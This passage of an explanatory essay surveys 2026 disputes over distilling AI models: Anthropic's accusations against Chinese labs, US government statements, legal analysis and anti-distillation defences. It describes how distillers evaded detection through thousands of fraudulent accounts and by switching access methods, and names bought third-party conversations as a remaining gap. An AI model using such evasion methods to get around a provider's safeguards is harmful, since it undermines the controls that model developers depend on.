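Safety behaviour doesn't transfer as reliably as the 2023 results suggest. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The prompts probably explain the difference. ShareGPT contains whatever people asked ChatGPT, including requests it declined, so the student models were trained on refusals. A developer who collects only coding and mathematics answers will get hardly any refusals. The smaller models distilled from R1 fit this explanation, since they reasoned well but were often unsafe before further safety training.

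### The disputes of 2026

For several years the terms of service had little practical effect on open developers. Lambert writes that academics and open-model builders in the US used to worry about them a lot, but the worry faded later in 2024 and nobody took action against the smaller builders. Disputes since then have mostly concerned large Chinese companies.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, as Qwen does for itself in SIGMA. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much, but estimated that the other two companies could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully.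 Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the extraction and also cites it to argue for export controls, so the number of exchanges alone is not enough to support its view of how much Chinese models depend on Claude.

The White House then took up the complaint in April, accusing mainly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. An analysis from Fudan University attributed the campaign against distillation to American unease over China's progress, especially in open-source models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to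 avoid detection. His statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, includes no evidence of how much K3 gained from distillation.

Kratsios also defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation, but objected to large-scale, covert copying (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). A House bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary guidance against distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among open-model developers.

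That line may be hard to draw in law. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that distillation doesn't fit the usual legal categories of theft well. A model isn't a legal author, so copyright generally doesn't protect its answers unless a person contributed enough to them. Trade secret law protects information that a company tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Distillers often break the terms of service, but since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, that alone generally doesn't count as computer fraud, though using false identities to get around a ban might. On this reading, a university that buys 50,000 answers under its own name risks a contract dispute, while a company running thousands of fake accounts risks much more. Distillation is also common among American companies. Elon Musk testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that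 xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

Technical barriers have probably had more effect than the law so far. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. According to 许, these methods include limits on access to Claude's reasoning and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, but it has only one unnamed source for this explanation. Collecting conversations from other people's accounts, as LMSYS did for Vicuna, is harder to stop. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn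 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) identifies buying third-party conversations as a remaining gap.

### Whether open teachers end the need for self-alignment

An open developer in 2026 can avoid most of these disputes. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly permits distillation, and Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models also have permissive licences. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can generate as many answers as they can afford, with the full reasoning visible, and Anthropic's access controls don't apply. With one of these models as a teacher, a group that only wants a polite, reasonably safe assistant has no legal or financial reason to start from a base model and sixteen principles.

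Distilling from an open-weight model doesn't resolve Sun and colleagues' objection that a distilled model depends indirectly on all the human labour behind its teacher. If American accusations that Chinese developers distilled closed models are right, a student of a Chinese open model may also be learning indirectly from Claude or GPT, and could inherit faults from a model its developers never used. If closed companies do stop other developers from training on their models' answers, later open-weight teachers may improve more slowly, although those already released will keep working.

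New restrictions could also apply to open teacher models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill would bar the US Department of Defense from using models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from them. The bill lists distillation as a form of derivation. OLMo 3, an American model, learned from DeepSeek-R1 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the Department might have to decide whether it is substantially derived from them. The provision was still a proposal in October 2026. If it passes, developers who want defence contracts will have a reason to generate their own data, but they could also meet the requirement with much less work by using an American open-weight teacher such as gpt-oss.

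The restrictions push companies near the frontier most strongly towards self-alignment, because the only models clearly better than theirs are closed. As early as 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). For smaller developers, the better reasons to use a model's own text are now technical. Reasoning models often lose less of their ability when they learn to refuse from their own traces, and a developer can get that benefit from a model that someone else has already aligned.
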